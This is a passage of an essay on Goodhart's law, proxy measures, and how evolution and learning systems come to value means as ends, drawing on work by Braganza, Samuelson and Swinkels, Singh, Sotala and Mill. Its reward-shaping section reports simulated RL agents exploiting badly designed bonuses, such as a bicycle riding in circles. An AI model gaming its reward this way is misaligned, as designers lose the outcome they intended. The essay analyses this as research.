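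Less drastic responses can also weaken a measure. Suppose an employer hires the applicant with the highest test score out of ten. Each score is the applicant's knowledge, with a standard deviation of 1, plus luck, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the person hired will be 1.38 above the mean in knowledge. Then applicants learn that the test decides who is hired, and they start cramming. If they all gain the same number of points, the employer still picks the same person and the extra work gets the applicants nothing, as with the two rivals who both worked hard for one post. But if some applicants cram better than others, and their gains vary independently of knowledge with a standard deviation of 1, the score becomes a worse measure of knowledge and the person hired will on average be only 1.03 above the mean.

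People can also exploit a measure without changing anyone's score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this with a pair of formulas:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

An agent who cares about G_R but selects on M_R, which includes an error X, can be misled when someone with a different aim, G_A, selects first on M_A. Suppose an employer wants able staff (G_R) and hires on an interview score (M_R), which is ability plus charm (X), each counted as +1 or −1. An adviser who wants his relatives hired (G_A) draws up the shortlist, keeping only charming relatives and charmless strangers (M_A). The shortlist looks fair because relatives may make up no more of it than they did of the applicants. But the relatives on it score 2 or 0 and the strangers score 0 or −2, so an employer who hires the highest scorer will hire a relative whenever any relative on the list is able.

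This example has little in common with the rat tails except that more than one person is involved. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects, for reasons like this, that the adversarial category may be too broad to be useful. The remedies do differ, since the Hanoi authorities needed a better measure, such as whole rats, while the employer needs to control who draws up the list.

Competition can lead people to exploit a measure even when they would prefer to do their jobs well. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, models a society that ranks people by a proxy, as universities rank scientists by publications or schools rank pupils by test scores. Each way of working contributes something to the proxy and something to the real goal. Braganza represents the proxy and the goal as directions with an angle *g* between them, and uses cos(g)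 to measure how much information the proxy carries about the goal. At 60 degrees, someone who works only for the proxy does half as much for the goal as someone who works only for the goal. At 90 degrees, the person working for the proxy contributes nothing to the goal, and at 120 degrees they harm it.

In each round of the model, agents adjust their effort according to how they rank. New agents then replace some of the lowest scorers, using methods learned from the winners with small changes. Methods that serve the proxy therefore spread, even if no individual decides to cheat. The agents' wish to serve the real goal limits this spread. The model settles at a fairly stable level of corruption, which depends on the strength of that wish and on how much information the proxy carries. The intensity of competition affects how fast the model reaches that level.

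The model shows that a few plausible assumptions are enough to produce lasting corruption, but not how much corruption there is in science or medicine. Braganza says that much of the evidence from real systems is qualitative and comes from interviews, editorials and surveys, because the parts of a goal that people neglect tend to be the parts that are hard to count. He also assumes that the proxy and the goal conflict, whereas in some professions good work may be the easiest way to score well.

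Random checks can make exploitation unprofitable without measuring the real outcome every time. If a false claim brings a bounty of 1 and detection brings a fine of 9, checking one claim in ten reduces the expected gain from cheating to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. This works only if the inspector can recognise a false claim, which is easy with rats and hard with research or friendship. An agent can also keep a second measure on which little depends. Braganza notes that such measures are not subject to the pressure as long as they play only a minor role in the competition. An employer could compare test scores with how new staff perform a year later to learn when the test had stopped working. If the employer then paid bonuses based on the one-year review, staff would have a reason to game the review as well.

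## Why would evolution or a designer reward a means instead of the end?

People and other animals seem to want food, rank and company for their own sake, not only as ways of getting descendants. This is puzzling because the traits that spread by natural selection are the ones whose owners leave more descendants. Selection therefore seems to be in the position of an employer who can measure the real outcome at once and so has no reason to pay by a proxy.

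*Toy model of human values*, a short forum post, compares people with the chess programs of forty years ago. The goal of chess is to win, and in this analogy the goal of evolution is the survival of genes. A person's wants stand in for that distant goal, just as the program's scores for unfinished positions stand in for winning. A commenter adds that status is like a good position on the board. Status raises fitness (success in leaving descendants) only on average, but it is an effective guide that takes little effort to use.

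The analogy is imperfect in an important way, because a chess program ignores its score for a position once its search reaches checkmate, whereas people still like sugar after learning that it is bad for them. In reinforcement learning terms, the score works as an estimate of value, and the liking works as a reward, which experience doesn't correct. The puzzle is why selection would favour fixed rewards for so many means, when it could favour a single reward for descendants and leave the creature to estimate the value of everything else.

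### One life against many

One reason is that a single life provides too little evidence. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) points out that organisms can't observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so they can't maximise it directly. Even counting children would teach them little. Suppose each child has a 60 percent chance of surviving on one diet and a 50 percent chance on another. A parent who raised five children on each diet would see more survive on the better diet only about half the time, and would see fewer survive on it about a quarter of the time. But in a population of many thousands, the parents who happened to like the better diet would almost certainly have more surviving children, and their taste would spread.

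Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, credit the economist Arthur Robson with this small-sample argument and add one of their own. They accept that a creature that understood its world perfectly would do best if it wanted only descendants. But real creatures must act on information that selection can't supply, such as where the game is this year, and they make mistakes in using it. A direct liking for food can make up for some of those mistakes.

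Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust tastes much more easily than it can improve beliefs. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever taste works best, however complicated the reasons. To give people the same guidance through beliefs, selection would have to build in knowledge of vitamin A, what it does in the body and how that affects their children.

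In their model, a creature can eat some food or leave it. Let *p* be its chance of surviving to breed if it eats, *q* its chance if it doesn't, and δ its own estimate of p − q. Breeding has a utility of 1, and eating has an extra utility *y*. The creature eats if

y + δ > 0

Provided that higher estimates never go with lower true differences on average, the best *y* for fitness satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

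In other words, the creature should be indifferent exactly when eating makes no difference on average.

In one of their examples, *q* is always 1/3, while *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The creature perceives *p* perfectly, but its impression of *q* is pure noise between 0 and 1. Since that noise averages 1/2, the creature leaves food too often, and the best correction is a liking for food with a strength of 1/3.

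| Creature | Chance of surviving to breed |
|---|---|
| Wants only to breed | 50.0% |
| Also likes eating (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Wants only to breed and knows both chances | 55.6% |

The liking recovers almost half of what the creature loses through ignorance. Selection could produce the liking in small steps, because each slight increase in *y* up to 1/3 improves the creature's chances.

The best strength of liking depends on the creature's mistakes in close cases, because a little extra liking changes its behavior only in those cases. Suppose that when the creature estimates the benefit of eating at δ, the true benefit averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. An estimate of 0.4 is too optimistic, since the true figure is 0.3. But when the estimate is −0.2, the true figure is 0, so the creature still needs a liking of 0.2 to avoid refusing food that would help. If its estimates were almost useless, with 0.05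 in place of 0.5, the best liking would be 2, and no belief about survival could outweigh it. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking as an example. People can delay it for a few seconds, but they are unlikely ever to have good information that they should stop blinking.

By the same reasoning, a creature doesn't need to directly like means that it understands well. For example, if it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it doesn't also need to like courtship.

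### A steak in the freezer

The most useful liking for a food can differ between situations. A hunter may have good evidence that a trip is dangerous this week, but poor evidence that he can safely skip a meal, since famine can follow many years of plenty. Selection should therefore favor hunters whose beliefs affect their decision to hunt more than their decision to eat a steak in front of them.

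In an example from Samuelson and Swinkels, the best extra utility is 1/8 for food the creature must go out and get, and 3/8 for food within reach. If selection can't attach two likings to the same food, it can get the same effect with a liking of 1/8 for eating and a displeasure of 1/4 at leaving visible food uneaten. This would explain temptation. A person who resists cashews is worse off when they are on the table than when they are in the pantry, and a dieter may sensibly keep the steak in the freezer.

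### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general definition. Take a learning agent with particular limits and a range of environments it might be born into. The optimal reward function is

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h) | the agent learns with reward r]

where *h* is the history of the agent's whole life and F(h) is its fitness. The reward tells the agent what to pursue, and during its life it learns a value function for the particular place where it lives. A reward for fitness itself is one of the candidates, so the best reward is never worse. Singh and colleagues used simulations to show that it can be much better.

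In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid with a box in each of two corners. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In the harder version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one gave the agent −0.05 at most moments when it was hungry but only −0.01 when it had just opened a box. The agent therefore played with the boxes long before they held food, and was ready when food appeared. With the best reward function based only on eating, the agent mostly waited beside one box until it closed again. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

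In another simulation, a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent couldn't see a worm until reaching it, and couldn't remember which corridors it had already searched. Its reward could include a bonus for novelty, 1 − 1/c, where *c* was the number of steps since it had last made the same move from the same place. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

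| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck because it expected worms where it had found them before. Planning further ahead wouldn't have helped, because the agent already planned with no depth limit and its model was wrong. With the novelty bonus, it explored the corridors systematically.

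*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) applied the idea to designers, who usually give an agent their own goal as its reward. In its experiment, an agent could see the worm but could look only a limited number of steps ahead. For some limits, adding a reward for novelty helped as much as two more steps of lookahead. With no lookahead, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. With eight or more steps, it could always plan its way to the worm, so the designer's own reward was already the best.

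Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds for unlimited agents in general. If "unlimited" means that an agent finds the best possible way of acting for whatever reward it has, then an unlimited agent given the designer's goal does as well by that goal as any agent could, and a different reward can't improve on it. A limited agent may pursue the designer's goal badly but a substitute well, in which case rewarding the substitute may serve the designer's goal better.

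The best substitute reward depends on the agent's limitation. In one environment, the agent couldn't tell apart two locations in a dark room. With the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other, and ate 0.014 worms per step. With a penalty for being where its predictions were unreliable, it went around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost the most possible. The same reward also worked well in an environment where a strong wind made the agent's predictions unreliable.

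These are small, artificial environments, and the researchers chose reward features they expected to help. The results show that a reward for a means can be better for a limited agent, but they don't show how often selection or a designer would find such a reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that trying every reward function in turn doesn't scale to larger problems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that gradually improves the reward while the agent learns.

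### Paying for progress

A designer can also reward a means without changing the goal, but the obvious method, a bonus for each useful step, is risky. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle with four positions in a row before a goal. The last move, into the goal, brings 100, and every other move brings −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three forward moves between the positions. A move back followed by a move forward now brings −1 + (3 − 1) = 1, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

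In a 1998 experiment that Klassen cites, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The cure is to charge for moving back what the bicycle gained by moving forward. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move

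γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where *s* is the old state, s′ the new one and γ the discount factor. In the example, γ is 1 and the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3 on top of its cost. Going back and forth costs 2 in total, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this method never changes which policy is best. When γ is below 1, the bonuses over a whole history add up to

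[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in some possible environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies the same.

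If the potential equals the true value of each state under perfect play, the agent can choose the best action by looking only one step ahead. A chess program's evaluation function estimates that value, so it would be a natural choice of potential. A designer can also build a potential from subgoals. In a test that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. If the journey takes about 40 steps, the potential rises by 8 with each flag, and the agent gets useful feedback long before it finishes. A poor potential may slow learning, but it can't make the agent prefer collecting flags to reaching the goal.

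*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts a plain bonus, which rewards the current level of the potential, with shaping, as researchers call Ng and colleagues' method, which rewards increases in it. A chess program with a plain bonus for material could gain by staying a queen ahead for as long as possible instead of giving checkmate.

Singh and colleagues argue that evolved wants can't work only through shaping. Shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates, so its effect disappears as experience replaces them. In the simulation with boxes, an interest in boxes that came from shaping could fade during the 10,000 steps without food. Shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, which is of little use to an agent that will never find it.

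A fixed reward for a means lasts longer, but it continues even when the agent no longer needs it. Suppose the worm-hunting agent became able to see worms and plan a route to them. With the best reward from the table, it would still get 0.89 for a move it had last made ten steps earlier, and only 0.15 for eating a worm. A designer who expects an agent to become more capable therefore has a reason to prefer shaping, even if a fixed reward works better at first.

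### Satisfaction that adjusts

We have assumed so far that a given experience always brings the same reward, but people get used to good fortune. One possible reason is that they can feel only a limited number of levels of satisfaction. Suppose a forager has ten levels, spread evenly over patches of 0 to 100 berries. If every patch this season has between 50 and 60, they all feel the same, so the forager has to choose between two patches at random and gets 55 berries on average. If the ten levels cover only the range from 50 to 60, the forager can nearly always tell which patch is better and gets almost 57 on average. If patches have 80 to 90 berries next season, the levels have to shift to that range, and a patch of 60 that used to feel excellent will feel disappointing.

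Other people's results can help set the scale. If a neighbour comes home with 85 berries, a forager who has been content with 55 learns that better patches exist. On this account, comparison with others matters because it provides information, whereas in the marriage model it mattered because rank decided who married whom.

Satisfaction relative to expectations needn't distort choices. If the potential is V*, the value of a state under perfect play, the reward after shaping is

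r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This reward averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any other. An agent with this reward is pleased only when things turn out better than expected, but it prefers the same policies as before.

The guarantee requires the expectation to depend only on the state, which may not be true when people form habits of consumption. Suppose a large meal this year brings 1 unit of satisfaction but raises the person's standards, which reduces next year's satisfaction by 0.5. The same meal next year also brings 1. If both meals contribute equally to survival, a person who foresees the change in standards will put off eating for no good reason. Someone who ignores the change will treat the meals as equally good, which is right for survival, but will be less satisfied next year than they expected.

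In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that selection can reduce this conflict by separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people later experience. This could explain why, as psychologists report, people routinely overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring.

### Are such explanations too easy?

Theorists can already invent an evolutionary purpose for almost any want, and these models make that easier. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, a creature's estimates of both options are right on average, yet selection favours a dislike of the food. The sign of *y* depends on details of the creature's errors that nobody has measured in our ancestors, so a theorist who starts with a known taste and picks errors to match it has explained very little.

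The theory is easier to test when it predicts a difference between two wants. Samuelson and Swinkels compare snakes with mushrooms. Suppose a swamp with poisonous snakes kills one visitor in a thousand and leaves the rest unharmed, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Someone who wrongly believes the mushroom is safe will usually fall ill once and stop eating it, but someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning and has a 63 percent chance of dying within a thousand visits. Reassurance should therefore reduce fear least when a danger kills without earlier warning. This fits the fact that many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms, but Samuelson and Swinkels already knew that when they built the explanation. A stronger test would rank many natural dangers by how much warning people get, then measure which fears persist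 after people learn that they are safe.

Their account of temptation also predicts something different from many economists' explanation of weak self-control, which is that people give too much weight to the present. If people only overweight the present, someone who is certain to refuse a dessert has no reason to avoid seeing it. The temptation account treats an uneaten dessert as unpleasant in itself, so it predicts that the same person should pay something to have the waiter take it away.

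An experiment could likewise separate the two explanations of why people compare themselves with others. If other people's success matters as information about what a worker could earn, the worker should become less satisfied on learning that a stranger in the same trade in a distant city earns more. If it matters because people compete for mates or houses, a richer neighbour in an unrelated trade should reduce the worker's satisfaction more than the stranger does.

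Singh and colleagues describe experiments on curiosity in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. These animals don't seem to have learned to like exploring because it led to food. An interest learned that way normally fades unless food keeps following, and theirs didn't. Children also start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn such a connection. Both findings suggest that exploration is rewarding from the start, as we would expect from the simulations. It is harder to make this case for money, which is too recent for selection to have produced a specific taste for it, so a person who wants money for its own sake has probably acquired that desire during their own lifetime.

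## Are human values estimates that have become ends?

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described how a person could acquire such a desire. He argued that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people want it for what it buys. Because they associate it with the things they have wanted to buy, they come to want it for itself, and that desire can keep growing while their desires for those things fade. Mill thought the same happens with power and fame, which bring some pleasure directly but attract people mainly by helping them get other things they want.

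Mill concluded that money can become part of a person's happiness, as music or health can. He needed this because he argued that people want only happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore objected that anyone who wants money for itself wants something other than pleasure, and that this is "in naked and glaring contradiction" with Mill's argument. Mill held that merely possessing money makes such a person happy, or that the person expects it to. His psychological claim could be true even if Moore was right about the argument.

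Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made a similar claim without the theory of happiness. He held that motives outlast their origins, whereas many psychologists of his time traced every adult motive to a few instincts or needs. For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, although careful work now loses him money. A student takes a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour, and stays with it for life.

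In reinforcement learning terms, Mill and Allport describe a stored value that has turned into a reward. This suggests testing whether someone still wants money after they have learned that it no longer leads to anything else they want. They should stop wanting it if it has only a stored value for them, and keep wanting it if it has become an end.

### Why wanting can outlast its reasons

Most of Allport's examples show only that a desire or activity continued after its original payoff had gone. A stored value can also do that for a while, because correcting it takes time. Suppose an agent adjusts the stored value V of some object after each experience with it:

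V ← V + α(G − V)

Here G is what the object led to this time, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate V. If V is 10, α is 0.1 and the object stops leading to anything, V is still about 3.5 after ten more experiences and about 0.05 after fifty. If the agent never encounters the object again, V stays at 10.

The banker may be in that position. He no longer goes to sea, so he never finds out what it would be like now that he doesn't need the wages. Allport also mentions phobias that last a lifetime after one shock, but people who avoid what they fear can't learn that it is harmless. Allport endorses the advice that drivers should drive again at once after an accident, which is what someone with a mistaken estimate ought to do.

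Habit is another possible explanation. Mill pointed out that people often keep doing things from habit that they no longer want to do. Some of Allport's evidence looks like habit. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often performed it when full, and rats trained on a long path used it for a time even after learning a shorter one. When factories withdrew special incentives for fast work, workers kept up the faster rate. These results don't show that the rats valued the long path or that the workers valued speed.

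Another of his examples is harder to explain away. A mother at first looks after an unwanted child for fear of what the neighbours will say. Decades later he is a disgrace to her and costs her money, yet she stands by him. She has had plenty of evidence that he won't support her in old age, and habit doesn't easily explain the new things she presumably does for him. But caring for a child may be rewarding from the start, in which case her love didn't begin as a means to anything. Allport also describes her as a familiar type, not as a person whose motives someone measured.

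A convincing test would therefore require the subject to do something new to get the object, which rules out habit. It would also give the subject long experience of the object without its payoff, which should make any stored value fade.

### Chips, cues and grapes

At Yale, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that delivered one grape per chip, according to the magazine *Natural History*. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite his 1936 work among the evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they respond to the food it can be exchanged for. Some writers thought the chip must have been a symbol for the animals. Skinner reports in *Cumulative Record* that he trained a rat to behave similarly, to show that ordinary conditioning could explain the behavior. Either way, the chimpanzees could exchange the chips for grapes, so they had good reason to want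 them as a means.

Even comparing how strongly a token and its reward motivate behavior is difficult. *Comparing the Reinforcing Efficacy of Tokens and Primary Reinforcers* (2020) notes that earlier studies found the two about equally effective, but that those studies also gave the direct rewards in the token tests, so the rewards themselves may have kept the subjects working.

Natural History also describes an animal named Trader who sometimes offered yellow chips that bought nothing, usually just after he had eaten a lot of his favourite food. The article suggests that he enjoyed making a deal for its own sake. Another explanation is that he was already full and would have wasted a good chip by spending it. That would explain why he chose worthless chips, but not why he offered any chips at all.

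A better experiment makes the reward worthless before the animal works for the cue that used to predict it. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes one with rats. The researchers showed the rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, until the cue alone made them salivate. They then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes animals associate a food with sickness. Finally, they introduced a lever that produced the cue but no food, and the rats pressed it repeatedly.

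Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the cue had become an end in itself. Habit is an unlikely explanation, since the rats apparently had no history of pressing that lever. But a stored value would produce the same result. If the sugar water was worth 10 and the discount factor was 0.9, the cue had a stored value of 9. The rats then learned that the sugar water was bad, but nothing had yet shown them that the cue was worth less. A rat relying on the stored 9 would still press eagerly, even though looking ahead to the sugar water would give it no reason to. With α at 0.1, the stored value would fall to about 3.1 after ten presses and 0.4 after thirty. To show that the cue had become an end, researchers would have to find that rats still worked for it long after a stored value should have fallen close to zero.

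The disagreement is partly about words. Rigoli and Lennon divide a decision-maker's knowledge into beliefs about what leads to what and judgements of how desirable each outcome is. They treat anything desirable without regard to what it leads to as an end, so their scheme has no separate category for stored values. Yet learning to value things this way has the same benefit and drawback as storing a value. They suggest that such learning evolved because it saves the brain from working out complex causal relations, though it leads to errors when the environment changes.

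Some wants change without new experience of the object. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but in an experiment that Sotala cites, salt-deprived rats began to want it before they had tasted it while deprived. The body's needs can apparently revise some values immediately, even though learning about the sugar water did not change the rats' interest in the cue.

People may also keep a verdict after losing their reason for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a story in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, using two kinds of contraception. Most people condemn it instantly, and some cite the risk of birth defects despite the contraception. They may be relying on a stored verdict, or they may doubt that the couple came to no harm.

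### Sotala's definition

Sotala based a definition of human values on this kind of learning. The definition starts from innate rewards, which selection would have shaped as the previous section described. The brain learns a value function from these rewards.

No two situations are exactly alike, so a learner has to group them. Suppose an action in situation s₁ brings a reward of 10, and one action leads from each of s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ to s₁. With a discount factor of 0.9, those four are each worth 9, however different they look. A learner can save effort by forming a single concept that covers all four and storing one value for it. Being respected could be such a concept. It covers a colleague's request for advice, an invitation to speak and a good table at a restaurant, which have little in common except what they tend to lead to.

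As evidence that learners form concepts in this way, Sotala cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program's internal representations of two screens were close together if the screens had similar prospects, sometimes even when they looked quite different. Screens that looked alike but had different prospects were further apart.

The feeling attached to a concept carries an estimate of that concept's value. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images they associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it independently of a person's general worldview. Feelings also spread from one situation to those that lead to it. Someone who fears snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion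 on which a friend might suggest one. In the Bellman equation, a bad state lowers the value of the states that lead to it in the same way.

Sotala concludes from these steps that human values are concepts that group situations in which people were rewarded, and that people come to value those concepts and situations for their own sake. He distinguishes such values from instrumental ones, which lose their appeal when they are no longer associated with the original reward.

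The last step is the weakest. The earlier ones explain how a concept gets a stored value, but a stored value falls when the rewards stop. Sotala sees an advantage in his definition because the brain constantly updates its value function, which explains how people's values change. But if ordinary updating could remove a value, the person was not yet holding it for its own sake. The definition needs another process that makes a concept rewarding in itself, and it needs to explain which concepts go through that process.

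Wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and an intervention can suppress either without the other. Sotala concentrates on liking because compulsions that people don't enjoy seem less important to them, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also says the framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against what they would like to want.

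### Landowners and aircraft

The definition is more useful when a new situation forces people to decide what they value. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land. Under that rule, once aeroplanes were invented, an airline would have needed permission from every landowner along its route. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new definition of ownership seemed right because it made air travel possible and barely weakened landowners' position.

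Suppose control of the lowest 150 metres is worth 10 to each owner, because it protects their light, their quiet and their right to build. Control of the air above that is worth 0.1, and being able to travel by air is worth 2. If every owner keeps full control, each gets 10.1. If every owner gives up control of the higher air, each gets 12. An owner who had stored only the figure 10.1 for "control of my land and everything above it" couldn't make this comparison without going back to what made control valuable and estimating each part separately.

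This method works well for estimates but less well for ends. Some owners may have valued complete control of their property for its own sake. They would have lost something under any new definition, and a list of what control was good for would omit that loss. The example also comes from Congress and a court, which had to weigh many people's interests, so it illustrates a method of revising values more than it supports a theory of how one person's mind works.

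### Values learned from other people

Sotala's definition refers to rewards the person has received, but people also pick up wants by watching others. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly. The discs didn't improve their performance until the children had watched others receive discs, though they couldn't see what the others had done to earn them. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this as imitation of a want that the children had inferred in their peers. The children may instead have concluded that discs must be good for something, in which case they had learned an estimate from other people's behaviour.

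In their theory, the structure of a society determines which things go with reward and punishment, and so which new wants people learn. Imitation slows changes in wants, because people continue to copy the wants of those around them. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed about a third of the population of Europe and left the surviving peasants with much more bargaining power. Some historians argue that peasants then came to covet freedom, and cite their frequent revolts as evidence. But the peasants may have wanted freedom all along and revolted when they had a better chance of getting it.

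Rigoli and Lennon admit that it is often unclear whether imitation creates a new end. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut may have come to like the haircut itself, or may think it will make other people like them. One could test this by checking whether the person keeps the haircut after moving somewhere where nobody admires it.

### Reward as evidence

On a rival account, people are uncertain about what they value, and reward is evidence about it. This fits remarks such as "I thought I wanted a career in law until I tried it." It also explains why people sometimes discount a pleasure. Suppose a new manager enjoys her first month in charge. She thinks there is an even chance that she values leading people, and an independent even chance that her staff are flattering her. Either would cause the enjoyment, and nothing else would. Her enjoyment therefore raises the probability that she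 values leading to two thirds. If she then learns that her staff were flattering her, it falls back to one half.

On this account, a person who learns that rank pleased them only because it brought friends should conclude that they probably never valued rank for itself. Allport would say that the desire may since have become independent of whatever caused it.

The main objection is that it's unclear what the manager's belief is about. If she loses interest in leading whenever she is ill, she could decide that illness interferes with her enjoyment of something she values, or that she values leading only when she is well. Both descriptions fit everything she has felt. Defenders of the account reply that her beliefs about her values can still help predict what she will enjoy, even if no separate object in her brain corresponds to them. Critics also point out that people often say they used to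 care about something and no longer do, rather than that they were mistaken.

Another objection, which also applies to Sotala's definition, is that people distinguish what they desire from what they value. Someone who keeps scrolling on a phone at two in the morning wants to continue, but would hardly say that doing so accords with their values. On one proposal, people value something only if they want it and also like the idea of themselves wanting or doing it. Another sign that people value something is that they would not want to lose the desire for it. Most people would be as happy for an itch to vanish as to scratch it, but someone who wants children would usually refuse a pill that removed the wish. A defender of the broader definition can reply that the person with the phone has two conflicting values and endorses only one way of settling the conflict. Sotala similarly suggests that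 a drug addict's desire to quit could be a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user.

### What a good feeling represents

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) argues that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent adaptive value, meaning how good or bad something is for an organism's survival and reproduction. Selection has fixed the value of some things, such as eating when hungry. Other things acquire value by predicting these. For example, a person who wakes up vomiting after eating chicken salad may be disgusted by chicken for weeks. The disgust represents chicken as harmful, which is mistaken if a virus caused the vomiting.

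Carruthers opposes the theory that a pleasant feeling is a command to get more of an experience and an unpleasant one a command to get less. A command can't be true or false, so on that theory the disgust would not be a mistake about chicken. Carruthers objects that people tend to stare at a gruesome accident, whereas a command to get less of the experience should make them look away. He also notes that the brain networks most involved in these feelings are largely separate from the regions that plan and start actions.

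If Carruthers is right, pleasure in high rank is an estimate of adaptive value, which hardly anyone cares about as such. Learning that his rank won't bring him more descendants therefore gives a man no reason to stop enjoying it. Carruthers also lists signs of admiration from other people among the things whose value natural selection has fixed, which fits Byrnes's proposal of an innate drive to feel liked or admired.

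### Rank or company?

Suppose that Ruth, as a lonely child, found that coming top of the class brought her friends, and she grew to love being top. She is now a hospital doctor in her fifties who wants to become head of her department, and her close friends don't care about her position. One of them could help her apply or encourage her to keep her evenings free. The post would leave her less time with people she loves, a loss of 2 units of utility. If rank has become an end for her, the post would also bring a gain of 5. If her love of rank is only an outdated estimate of the company that rank brings, the gain would be 0. If *p* is the probability that rank has become an end, the post's expected utility is 5*p* − 2, so the friend should help her apply if *p* is above 0.4.

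Allport would say that Ruth's childhood is now only history, and Mill would say that the post would be part of her happiness. Her friend also has reason to help her get it because tracing desires back to their origins has no obvious stopping point. Ruth's love of company presumably exists because it helped her ancestors leave descendants, but giving her more descendants instead of friends would not help her. Her friend would need a reason to go back exactly one step. The story about her childhood may also be wrong, and if explaining where a wish came from were enough to justify overriding it, people could override almost any wish.

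The friend does have a reason to stop at company and not go on to descendants, because Ruth still wants company and the post would leave her with less of it. She has never wanted descendants in that sense. If she has always been near the top, she has had little chance to learn that her friends would stay if she weren't, so she may never have seen the evidence against her estimate. She would then be like the students who worked longer for points that bought a less popular ice cream, and more points would not have helped them. Mill approved of the love of power and fame only up to the point where they do more harm than good to the general happiness, which includes the happiness of the candidate who would lose the post to Ruth.

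I think the origin of her desire should matter to the friend only as a clue to what Ruth would want if she understood her situation. The friend can tell her the story and ask whether it seems true to her. They can talk about whether she was glad, a year later, of earlier promotions that brought her no new companions. The friend can also ask whether she would mind losing the ambition. If she still wants the post after this, the friend should help her apply, even if the ambition began in a lonely classroom.

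Such a conversation could change the desire as well as reveal it. Sotala observes that when people settle a conflict between intuitions, the losing intuition may weaken, so the order in which they consider things can determine the outcome. If the friend begins with the lonely classroom, Ruth may give up the post, and if the friend begins with her best years at work, she may apply. She could be sincere either way. Sotala suggests that a machine that helps people to reflect should ask whether the person, given their present values, would approve of the influence itself, and a friend can do the same. Ruth would probably welcome an honest conversation, but not a month of dinner invitations timed to make her miss the deadline. If honest conversations in a different order would still lead her to different choices, there may be no fact about which one she really wants, and the friend should leave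 the decision to her.

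## How does a learning system come to value intermediate things?

Ruth's love of rank formed decades before her friend thought to ask about it, so the friend can only guess at its history. In a computer program, researchers can watch a stored value form step by step. Many programs learn such values by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each state using the estimated value of the state that follows. After going from state *s* to state s′ and receiving reward *r*, the program makes this change:

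V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

As before, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of each adjustment. The term in square brackets, called the temporal-difference error, compares the program's estimate after the step with its estimate before.

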